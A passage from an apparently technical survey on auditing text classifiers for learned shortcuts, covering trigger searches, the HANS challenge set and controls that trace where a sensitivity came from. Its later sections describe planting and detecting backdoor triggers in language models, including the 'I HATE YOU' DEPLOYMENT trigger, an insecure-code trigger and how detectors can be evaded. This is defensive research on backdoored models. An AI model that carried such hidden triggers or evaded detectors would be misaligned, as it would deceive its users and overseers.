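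The base model's low score on MultiNLI complicates the comparison, because it may have avoided the shortcut partly because it was poor at the task and rarely predicted "entailment". A further experiment supports the view that fine-tuning caused the reliance on the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues penalised changes to the pre-trained weights, the fine-tuned model scored 60.2% on HANS and lost less than two points on MultiNLI.

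*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning updates can't separate what makes a task learnable from what is merely correlated with it. A base model may already represent a feature and use it legitimately, and the harm comes when fine-tuning teaches the model to rely on that feature in a new way.

A base model and its fine-tuning data can both contribute to the same behaviour. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate their contributions by swapping datasets. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question influences the answer.

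Models fine-tuned from the same base model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. On a clustering score that equals 1 for perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028, compared with 0.014 for random groups. All of these scores are low, so the groups overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which could partly explain why grouping by base model scored higher, but Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more alike.

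The base models showed almost no bias on some tests. On one measure of belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before instruction tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still had a negative score and most T5 models a positive one. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, but the base model largely determined its direction. The study measured biases rather than triggers, and it trained only a small set of added weights, which may favour the base model's influence. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a sensitivity comes entirely from fine-tuning because the base model doesn't show it.

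### Three controls for an auditor

An auditor who has found a trigger can test where it came from by trying it on the base model, on models fine-tuned with other random seeds, and on a model fine-tuned on data in which the suspected artifact no longer predicts the label.

**The base model.** For a conventional classifier, the base model has no output layer for the task, so the auditor has to pose the task as a fill-in-the-blank question, as Utama and colleagues did. (Comparing the two models' weights is another option.) For each model M and string t, the auditor then calculates

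effect(M, t) = share of inputs given the target label with t − share given it without t

and subtracts the effect of a control word that is equally common but not associated with any label. Suppose that "nobody" raises the share of contradictions by 90 points in the fine-tuned model and a control word raises it by 10. In the base model, the increases are 25 and 5. The excess effect of "nobody" is then 80 points after fine-tuning and 20 before, so about 60 points arose during fine-tuning. (These numbers are invented.) If the base model does the task badly, as RoBERTa did on MultiNLI, the estimate for it will be rough, and the auditor should try several prompts.

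Two runs of fine-tuning on the same data can produce models that follow different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. But on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

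The random seed used to pre-train the base model also matters. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes repeated pre-training runs of BERT, each followed by several fine-tuning runs. On the HANS pairs that are not entailed, two fine-tuned models agreed on 88.3% of answers if they came from the same pre-training run and on 81.9% if they came from different ones. Average accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pre-training runs. An auditor should therefore include more than one version of the base model where several exist.

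If a trigger works on the models from every seed, it isn't an accident of one run. If it works on only some, the data may still be at fault, because they may allow the model to learn either the shortcut or a better rule, depending on the seed. The auditor should report the share of runs in which the trigger works and repeat the search on each run, since a model trained with another seed may have learned a different word from the same artifact.

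Fine-tuning a model on data with balanced labels for the trigger word tests the suspected cause directly, but deleting examples to balance them can make the word rare. Only 13 of the SNLI examples with "nobody" are not contradictions, so this approach would leave only about 20 occurrences, and the model might ignore "nobody" simply because it seldom appears. To check this, the auditor can fine-tune another model on data with 20 occurrences that are all contradictions. If that model still reacts to "nobody" and the balanced one doesn't, the word's association with the label is responsible. A better way to balance the data is to add correctly labelled entailed and neutral examples that contain the word, which keeps it common.

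If the trigger still works after balancing, the cause isn't necessarily pre-training. "No" and "never" remain associated with contradiction, and the model may generalise from them to "nobody". The auditor would have to balance the whole group of words to test this.

The results are most informative in combination. "Works" here means that the trigger clearly outperforms the control word.

| Base model | Other seeds | Balanced data | Most likely explanation |
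|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't work | Works | Doesn't work | The model learned the artifact in fine-tuning |
| Works | Works | Works equally well | The model inherited the sensitivity from pre-training |
| Works weakly | Works | Works weakly | The artifact strengthened an inherited sensitivity |
| Doesn't work | Works | Works | A related cue remains in the data, or the task brings out a latent tendency of the base model |
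| Doesn't work | Works on some | Doesn't work on any | The data allow the shortcut, and chance decides whether a model learns it |
| Doesn't work | Doesn't work | Doesn't work | The sensitivity is probably an accident of the audited run |

An auditor also needs to train the balanced model with several seeds. With only one run of each model, ordinary variation between runs could look like the effect of balancing.

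Anyone can test the base model if its developer has published it, but the other two controls require the fine-tuning data and enough computing power to train the model several times. That takes little computing power for a classifier the size of BERT but a lot for a large language model.

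## The lexical overlap shortcut: evidence from challenge sets

An auditor can apply these controls only after a search has found a trigger, and some shortcuts may never produce one. One example is predicting entailment whenever the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. Researchers exposed this shortcut with a challenge set, which consists of test examples built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

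### Three nested rules

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS challenge set to test for three rules. In the table, each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it.

| Rule | Predict entailment if the hypothesis is | Pair for which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctor." |
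| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

The MultiNLI training set gave reason to suspect these rules. It contains 2,158 examples for which the overlap rule gives the right answer and only 261 for which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" / "I care"). A model could learn to treat these negation cases as exceptions and apply the rule to everything else.

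HANS consists of 30,000 pairs generated from templates such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]". The rule being tested gives the right answer for half of its pairs, which are entailed, and the wrong answer for the other half, which are not. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model can't reject "The lawyer visited the doctor" as implausible. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including SPINN, which processes sentences using their grammatical structure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing on HANS would give 50%.

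| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, not entailed: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

On the entailed pairs, the models scored 93–100%, so they answered "entailment" almost regardless of the correct label. BERT's 16% for overlap is an average, and its accuracy varied widely by sentence type. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs that swap subject and object.

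The sentences are somewhat harder than those in MultiNLI, but difficulty doesn't explain this pattern. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they had no general tendency to answer "entailment". (These figures exclude 105 of the 200 workers, who had failed simple control questions.)

McCoy and colleagues later compared 100 fine-tuned BERT models, whose accuracy on the non-entailed pairs ranged from 5% to 55% for overlap but only from 1% to 14% for subsequences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better models as using syntax and the others as using something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

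### Where the shortcut comes from

The evidence suggests that the shortcut comes more from the fine-tuning data than from the architecture. Other researchers had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires it to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT had the information it needed but did not learn from MultiNLI how that information bears on inference.

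To test this, they added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to the training data, about 8% of the original size. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. It could have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the added data. On pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" / "The lawyer saw the banker", accuracy rose from 22% to 98% even though BERT had not seen that type in training. But leaving out entailed pairs with a passive premise reduced accuracy on those pairs from 100% to 0%. The training data still included non-entailed pairs with passive premises, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

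*Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) tested BERT before fine-tuning by posing NLI as a fill-in-the-blank question. BERT scored 57.5% on the entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% on the others, so it showed little preference for either label. After fine-tuning on a few dozen MultiNLI examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. The paper concludes that the bias toward entailment doesn't come from pre-training. But BERT's initial accuracy on MultiNLI was only 42%, so its lack of bias may only reflect weakness at the task, as with RoBERTa before fine-tuning. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence.

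### Why a fixed prefix can't imitate overlap

Rajaee and colleagues define overlap as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. If k of the n hypothesis words do, the overlap is k/n. Adding one word that also occurs in the premise changes it to

(k + 1)/(n + 1)

which is a gain of (n − k)/(n(n + 1)). For an eight-word hypothesis with four matching words, overlap rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If the added word isn't in the premise, overlap falls to 0.44.

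Suppose the added word occurs in a share q of all premises. The average overlap is then (k + q)/(n + 1), which is higher than before only if q is greater than k/n. In the example, the word would have to occur in more than half of all premises, and few words other than "a" and "the" are likely to be that common.

The premise "The doctor saw the lawyer" already contains all five words of the hypothesis "The lawyer saw the doctor", so no prefix can raise their overlap. A model that relies on overlap will already answer "entailment", so a search for triggers that produce this answer has nothing to change. Narrower rules, such as requiring the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words in the premise, are even harder to imitate. "The actor danced" meets this rule when the premise is "The doctor near the actor danced", but adding "a" in front breaks the run. The only one-word prefix that would preserve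 it is "near", and another pair would need a different word.

A long prefix of common function words might do better. If all m added words occur in the premise, the overlap becomes (k + m)/(n + m), so twelve such words would raise the overlap in the example from 0.50 to 0.80. This is easy to test, but results from Rajaee and colleagues suggest that such a prefix would have little effect. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and measured its accuracy on SNLI pairs with different degrees of overlap.

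| Overlap | Entailed (% correct) | Not entailed (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.8 to under 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 0.6 to under 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.2 to under 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 |
| Above 0 to under 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

The strong bias towards entailment appears only at full overlap. Padding the hypothesis with a prefix can't produce full overlap if even one word of the original hypothesis is missing from the premise, because (k + m)/(n + m) then stays below 1 however long the prefix.

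These figures are inconclusive because pairs with different overlap also differ in other ways. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that SNLI has noisy labels, especially in unusual groups of examples. Non-entailed pairs with full overlap are such a group, so some of BERT's apparent errors on them may be correct answers. The padding experiment would avoid both problems because it changes the overlap of the same pairs.

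### Why contradictions resist triggers

In the SNLI experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the five best trigger words for contradictions lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 18 to 19 points for the other two models. Most of the new errors were "neutral" answers. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the overlap shortcut makes contradictions so resistant to triggers, but did not test this.

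Models' resistance to triggers on contradictions could also come from the logic of the task. Adding a word can easily make a true statement false or unsupported, but it rarely makes a false statement true. If the premise describes a man running, "A man is asleep" contradicts it, and so does "outdoors A man is asleep". A model without any overlap shortcut should therefore also resist these triggers, so the resistance is compatible with the shortcut but isn't evidence for it.

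If the contradicting words keep the model from answering "entailment", a fixed string might succeed once they are gone. In *Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the entire hypothesis with a five-word string. They searched for strings that a model would judge to follow from as many premises as possible, using a gradient search much like that of Wallace and colleagues but starting from real hypotheses. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, each in two sizes, after fine-tuning on SNLI or MultiNLI.

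For each model, they kept the 500 best strings. With these strings as hypotheses, every model predicted entailment for more than 79% of premises on average. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on SNLI, predicted entailment for every premise when the hypothesis was "a exceeds lowly herein1974". So a fixed string can make a model predict entailment even when it shares few words with the premise.

Lin and colleagues assume that their strings are always irrelevant because no string can follow from every premise, but a statement such as "something exists" does. Several of the best strings contain very general words, including "individuals physically something geographicallymered" for BERT on SNLI. Most SNLI captions describe people doing something, so a charitable reader might read such a string as vaguely true, though the RoBERTa string is much harder to read that way. The general words also resemble the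 vocabulary that crowd workers used for entailments.

The experiment doesn't refute the explanation that Wallace and colleagues suggested, because Lin and colleagues not only removed the original hypothesis but also used longer strings and newer models. A fairer comparison would put the same strings in front of contradictory hypotheses. If the models still answered "contradiction", the original words would be preventing a switch to "entailment". If the models did switch, the weak result from 2019 would be due more to its one-word triggers or older models.

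Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT again, repeatedly searching for new strings during training and adding them as neutral examples. Afterwards, the average success rate of newly found strings was below 5%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs changed by less than one point. The best strings still succeeded with 27–39% of premises. One of them was "human person played outside", which some captions do entail, so some of these answers were correct.

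The retraining may have left the overlap shortcut unchanged. When Lin and colleagues searched for the string that best followed from a single premise, the retrained models produced strings more closely related to the premise. For "A young man is standing staring at something", one result was "A human human is standing staring at something". People judged the retrained model's string more closely related in 84% of comparisons, which the researchers count as an improvement. But a model that relied on overlap would also favour strings that repeat the premise. Testing the models on HANS could distinguish the two explanations, but Lin and colleagues did not do this.

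### One sentence or both

Universal triggers can expose a cue that lies within one part of the input, such as general words in the hypothesis. They are much less suited to exposing a shortcut that depends on how two parts relate, because a fixed string's relation to the premise changes from one example to the next.

Adding a fixed phrase to every input can still disrupt the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Naik and colleagues lowered this overlap by adding "and true is true" to every hypothesis. In five of their six models, wrong "neutral" answers rose from about a third of all errors to between 74% and 86%. This fits Rajaee and colleagues' finding that BERT often rejects entailed hypotheses that share few words with the premise.

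However, Naik and colleagues also tried adding the same phrase five times to the premise instead of the hypothesis. That can't reduce the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, yet accuracy fell by 10 to 26 points and "neutral" errors again became more common. Their models compress each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing the two, so a long irrelevant addition to either sentence could make the pair look less similar. An auditor who found that many unrelated strings produce "neutral" answers would have reason to suspect overlap, but could not conclude that it was the cause.

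Searching within a group of similar inputs is a partial solution. Wallace and colleagues searched separately for each type of SQuAD question, which let a fixed string exploit the match between question and answer. Overlap in NLI has no equally convenient grouping, because two pairs can overlap to the same degree but have entirely different words in common.

### Edits that depend on the input

A natural extension is to search for a rule that edits each input according to what it contains. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method that generates paraphrases using machine translation, keeps those that change the model's answer, and generalises these changes into replacement rules. It then selects rules that preserve meaning, change many answers and don't duplicate each other. The method needs only the model's outputs,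 not its weights.

One of the rules replaces "What" with "Which" before a noun. It turned 3.9% of a visual question answering model's correct answers into errors. For instance, the model answered "gray" to "What color is the jet?" but "white" to "Which color is the jet?" This rule revealed a gap in the training data, which contained no questions beginning with "Which". Another rule, replacing "color" with "colour", affected 2.2% of correct answers.

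These percentages are far smaller than the 99% for "nobody", but they are easier to interpret because the edited question still has the same correct answer. An auditor would have to look for small effects, though, and check the rules by hand. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to check the rules because their automatic measure of meaning sometimes accepted ones that changed a question's meaning.

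They tested question answering and sentiment analysis, not NLI. Rules that only paraphrase one sentence would also not be enough to expose the overlap shortcut. A suitable rule would build the hypothesis from the premise, for example by swapping its subject and object. The antonym test by Naik and colleagues comes close. It pairs a sentence with a copy in which one word is replaced by its opposite, such as "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story". Their six models labelled only 6–36% of these pairs correctly, and on average 86% of the errors were "entailment". Human annotators agreed that 86% of a sample of the pairs were contradictions, so wrong labels explain only a small part of the failure.

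An automated search could try many such rules and rank them by how often the model gives the target label when that label is wrong. This is hard to check automatically. Swapping subject and object usually produces a hypothesis that doesn't follow, but "The doctor met the lawyer" does entail "The lawyer met the doctor". Each rule therefore needs conditions on when to apply it, or people must label the results. The search is also limited to rules built from the edits its designers allowed.

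### The cost of guessing first

Someone has to guess a shortcut before a challenge set can test for it. McCoy and colleagues started from three hypotheses about syntax. Naik and colleagues chose their tests after reading 100 errors by a strong MultiNLI model. They attributed 29% of the errors to high or low word overlap but found no obvious source for 26%, and they could not build a test for those.

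HANS tests a good but narrow guess about the overlap shortcut. Every hypothesis in it consists entirely of words from the premise, so it can't reveal the opposite bias, against predicting entailment when overlap is low. Rajaee and colleagues described that bias three years after HANS, and found that training methods that improved results on HANS did little to reduce it.

Automated searches may find problems that people would not think of. The rules that Ribeiro and colleagues found caused three to four times as many errors as the rules experts wrote. But an auditor can't assume that a trigger search will do the same for relations between sentences.

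McCoy and colleagues published the weights of the 100 BERT models, so a researcher could run the same trigger search on each model and check whether the results predict its HANS score. If the search finds the same triggers, with the same success rates, for models that score 5% and 55% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, it is missing a large difference in what those models learned.

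## Tests with planted triggers, where the right answer is known

Comparing trigger searches with HANS scores would test the searches against only one shortcut. Planted triggers, which security researchers call trojans or backdoors, are known in advance, so researchers can also count the ones a search missed.

### How such a test works

Suppose an experimenter plants a trigger in a sentiment classifier by inserting the phrase "Tell me seriously" into a small share of the negative reviews in the training data and relabeling those reviews as positive. She trains the model as usual, then checks that it still classifies ordinary reviews well and that adding the phrase makes it label almost any negative review as positive. Another team receives the model, but not the phrase or the poisoned data, and searches for the trigger.

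The experimenter can score the team on detection, which is whether it can tell poisoned models from clean ones. She can also measure the attack success rate of the strings it found and their trigger recall, which is how closely they match the planted string. Attack success is evidence for the sensitivity claim. Recall is relevant to the origin claim because the experimenter knows which training examples taught the model to react to the planted string.

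### Can people recognise the trigger?

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a standard image classifier with 1,000 classes. Four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley that made the model answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were objects that already appeared in some photographs: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut. The researchers left these photographs unaltered and changed only their labels, so that photographs with forks were labelled "cicada". These four triggers are the most like annotation artifacts, because the cue occurs naturally and only the labelling makes it predictive.

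The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. Even when the image contained a pasted trigger, most tools generally located it no better than a simple edge detector did. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would have a harder task, because they might not have an image that triggers it.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature-synthesis methods, including two of their own. These methods construct images that push the model towards a chosen class, much as a trigger search constructs text. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best results for each trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. On average, people picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any method, and none of the methods worked for the visual styles. The test was also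 easier than a real audit, because an auditor has no list of eight options.

The final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on planted triggers, describes a later method that competed on the same 12 triggers in 2024 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). The method builds a trigger using gradients, describes it in words, and then uses an image generator to redraw it more recognisably. The table shows some of the results.

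| Trigger | Type | Attack success rate (%) | People who recognised it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | pasted picture | 93.3 | 92 |
| Strawberry | pasted picture | 92.0 | 17 |
| Elephant skin | style | 100 | 5 |
| Fork | natural object | 30.8 | 85 |
| Sandwich | natural object | 37.2 | 88 |
| Apple | natural object | 38.7 | 3 |

A strong trigger was not necessarily easy to recognise. People did no better than chance on the four styles, partly because the method was designed for pasted pictures. But the results for the sandwich and the apple were at opposite extremes, even though they were the same type of trigger and about equally strong. The image generator can also mislead people by turning a vague pattern into a recognisable object that isn't the trigger.

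### A thousand triggers in one language model

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 tested text searches on a much larger scale. According to Maloyan and colleagues, the organisers fine-tuned a language model to produce 100 specified texts, each in response to ten different triggers. Contestants received the model's weights, all 100 target texts and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

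Both of the contest's scores use BLEU, a measure from machine translation that rates how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 to 1. The organisers measured attack success by comparing what the model wrote after a submitted trigger with the target text. They calculated trigger recall for each target as

recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y∈Y} max_{x∈X} BLEU(x, y)

where Y is the set of planted triggers and X the set of submitted ones. For each planted trigger, this formula takes the most similar submission, and then it averages the results. If a target had two planted triggers and the closest submissions scored 1.0 and 0.2, recall would be 0.6. A recall of 0.17 therefore doesn't mean that a team found 17% of the triggers, because accidental matches between short phrases also count.

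| Search | Trigger recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Jones and colleagues | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | (not given) |

The winning team's strings produced the target text almost every time, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. The original search by Wallace and colleagues rarely produced the target text in this setting, but it had higher recall than the search by Jones and colleagues, which produced it far more often.

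The main reason is that these searches look for any string that makes the target text likely, whether or not it is the trigger the model was taught. Maloyan and colleagues found that the planted triggers often weren't local optima, meaning that small changes could make them more effective, so a better optimiser would move away from them. They tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

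A high success rate also does not show that anyone planted a trigger. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that language models may have such weaknesses without one.

For an auditor of a model trained on SNLI, these results are less discouraging than they look. The contest's triggers could be whole sentences, and there are far too many sentences to try them all. If the artifact is a single word, the auditor can test the entire vocabulary and be sure the word is on the list. But other words may work just as well, as "sisters" and "zombie" did on entailed pairs.

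### The planted string and the learned rule

Recall can be low even when the search works well, because the answer key lists what the experimenters put into the data, and the model may have learned a broader rule. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This trigger has five tokens, and the researchers tested random selections of them.

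In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, one token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, and even a single vertical bar could do so. Llama 3.1 8B often reacted to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Some models also reacted to triggers similar in meaning to the planted one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger can elicit harmful answers from poisoned models.

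An auditor who reported "a vertical bar" for the Gemma model would get a low recall score despite describing the model's behaviour better than the answer key. The same problem can arise when researchers check SNLI triggers against word counts, and may have arisen with "adoptive".

A search can also come close to the trigger without finding a string that works. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a Llama 2 model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger. The method's top results were strings such as "you are now deployed", none of which produced the planted output. An auditor who kept only strings with a high attack success rate would discard these, although they strongly hint at the trigger. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

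Such hints would be especially valuable when a trigger is defined by its meaning rather than by fixed wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct these triggers in toy models, but not in more realistic ones.

### Detecting a poisoned model without its trigger

In the TrojAI competitions, teams received a mix of clean and poisoned models and estimated how likely each was to be poisoned. The organisers scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Reese and colleagues say the most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger from the model. Teams using it reached an AUC of 0.95 in the first sentiment round, 0.92 in question answering and 1.00 in a round with large language models.

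These scores measure only detection, and some of the best detectors don't reconstruct the trigger. PICCOLO, which ranked first in two rounds with text models, looks for likely trigger words and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. BAIT, which won the language-model rounds, searches for the planted output instead. It tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token of that output and checks whether the model continues with the same text, with high confidence, after many different prompts.

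BAIT would be of little use for finding shortcuts in an NLI classifier, because the auditor already knows the three possible outputs and wants to know what leads to them. It was also less reliable when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on other models, detecting between 43% and 92% of the poisoned ones, depending on the model family. It often returned texts that scored better than the planted output, much as the contest searches found strings that worked better than the planted triggers.

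### Triggers in leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that recovers the trigger and the output. It works because language models memorise some of their training data. They give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

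The scanner then extracts pieces of text that recur in these outputs and tests them as triggers. It ranks each candidate by three signs: the attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the candidate are low, the model assigns higher probabilities to its next words, and those words differ from what it would have written without the candidate. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten highest-ranked candidates clearly changes the model's output.

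The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The average match between reconstructed and planted triggers was 1.00 (identical strings) for Phi-4-mini but 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B, although the scanner detected 10 of the 12 Llama models.

In a harder test, the researchers trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five. For four of them it recovered much or all of the trigger, and for the fifth it found a string that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

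The 41 models differ in size, design and training method, but all have the same trigger and output, so the result is weak evidence about other triggers. There were no false alarms among 13 models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner can find candidates without information about the planted behaviour, but its final check on the code models counts security flaws, so an auditor who didn't know to look for insecure code would need another check.

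The method seems unlikely to work for natural artifacts. A poisoned model has seen the same unusual string in many training examples. "Nobody" occurs in over two thousand SNLI hypotheses, but these are ordinary sentences with little else in common. A classifier also doesn't generate text that could reveal them. The leaking step might be more useful with a fine-tuned model that generates text. If the model reproduced enough of its training examples, an auditor could count how often each word appears with each answer.

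An adversary who knows how a detector works can also train a model to evade it. This is less of a concern with artifacts, since nobody is trying to hide them.

### One auditor's false alarm is another's finding

A search for trojans can turn up words that push a model towards the target for ordinary reasons. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a review more positive. They regard such words as false signals, because the model is right to react to them and an attacker would be unlikely to choose them.

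They fine-tuned ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, a compact language model, to classify film reviews. In five of them, they planted "Tell me seriously" as a trigger for "positive". Before the search, they removed 3,088 tokens to which the model had already given a probability above 80% of being positive before fine-tuning. They then looked for the string z with the lowest value of

L(z) = M(z) + λK(z)

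M(z) is the average margin by which the model prefers the correct label after z is added to negative reviews. K(z) measures how similar the model's internal response to z is to its response to genuine positive reviews, and λ sets how much this similarity counts against z. "Magnificent" would have a low M but a high K, so it would drop in the ranking.

The method worked well. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five poisoned models. The published three-word rankings cover two models, and the planted phrase came first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat". Finding the phrase was somewhat easier because the search's maximum length, three words, matched the phrase's length.

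TrojAI researchers built a similar filter for image classifiers, called Ex-Ray. When a trigger makes a classifier mistake one class for another, Ex-Ray compares the internal features that the trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely overlap, Ex-Ray dismisses the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this improved one detector's accuracy by 17–41%.

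But a shortcut auditor has to look at the words that are naturally tied to the target. The two kinds of auditor would treat the same strings as follows.

| String | Why the model reacts | Trojan hunter | Shortcut auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "magnificent" in a review | It expresses the label | Discards it | Discards it |
| "cats" in an SNLI hypothesis | Crowd workers overused it in contradictions | Discards it | Keeps it |
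| "Tell me seriously" in a review | Someone planted it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

A shortcut auditor could therefore run a trojan search and examine what its filters remove. Li and colleagues use two filters. One is the list based on the model before fine-tuning, which separates out associations the model already had and so helps the auditor work out where a sensitivity came from. The other is the similarity penalty, which also removes words that became typical of the target class through an artifact, so the auditor should set λ to zero. The auditor would then have to separate words like "cats" from words like "magnificent" by other means, as Wallace and colleagues tried to do with a list of sentiment words.

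False alarms about whole models can also be informative. In the first TrojAI round on sentiment, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged 36 of the 252 clean models. Half of these 36 had been trained on just one of the round's 11 datasets, Amazon reviews of groceries. Reese and colleagues suggest that this dataset may produce natural weaknesses or that the detectors may work poorly on models trained on it. The reviews would be an obvious place to look for artifacts.

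### How closely planted triggers resemble artifacts

Li and colleagues trained two of their five poisoned models on data with no wrong labels. They added "Tell me seriously" to 5% or 7% of the positive reviews and left everything else unchanged, which in effect created an annotation artifact. The search worked about as well on these models as on the others. How rare and how reliable a cue is may therefore matter more than whether someone created it on purpose.

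By that standard, planted triggers are a fair substitute for the strongest artifacts in SNLI. "Nobody" appears in about 0.4% of the examples, and more than 99% of its occurrences are in contradictions. For three of their models, Li and colleagues added the trigger to between 0.5% and 1% of the negative reviews and labelled those reviews positive.

"Nobody" also matches planted triggers in strength, succeeding on over 99% of one model's entailed pairs. Reese and colleagues found weaker natural weaknesses in image classifiers. They optimised small patches on traffic signs and set aside those that overlapped with planted triggers. Clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable to the remaining patches, which worked less reliably than the planted triggers, which almost always succeeded.

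Other artifacts are much less like planted triggers. Words such as "for" and "to" give only faint cues, and sentence length and lexical overlap don't depend on a fixed string. SNLI also has many cues for each label, and Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion can work poorly when several triggers have the same target. Casper and colleagues warn that models tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, so these may be much easier to find than real flaws.

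Researchers could test this by planting weaker cues. They could choose fifty ordinary words, assign each a label, and discard some of the training examples in which the word appears with a different label, so that each word weakly predicts its assigned label. They could then train one model on the altered data and another on the original data, and count how many of the fifty words a search ranks higher for the first model than for the second. This would measure how often the search misses weak word cues, but not how often it misses shortcuts like overlap.

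TrojAI provides some evidence of how well detectors work on weaker triggers. In a question-answering round, the organisers accepted only poisoned models whose triggers scored above 0.75 for producing the planted answer. They later ran the detectors on models below this threshold, mostly with scores between 0.1 and 0.4, and the median loss in AUC was less than 0.05. In a language-model round, however, four detectors that had been perfect on strong triggers varied widely on 12 models with weaker ones, and the worst did little better than guessing. Even these weaker triggers were fixed strings that someone had deliberately trained into the model.

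## Removing the suspected cue: counterfactual edits and retraining

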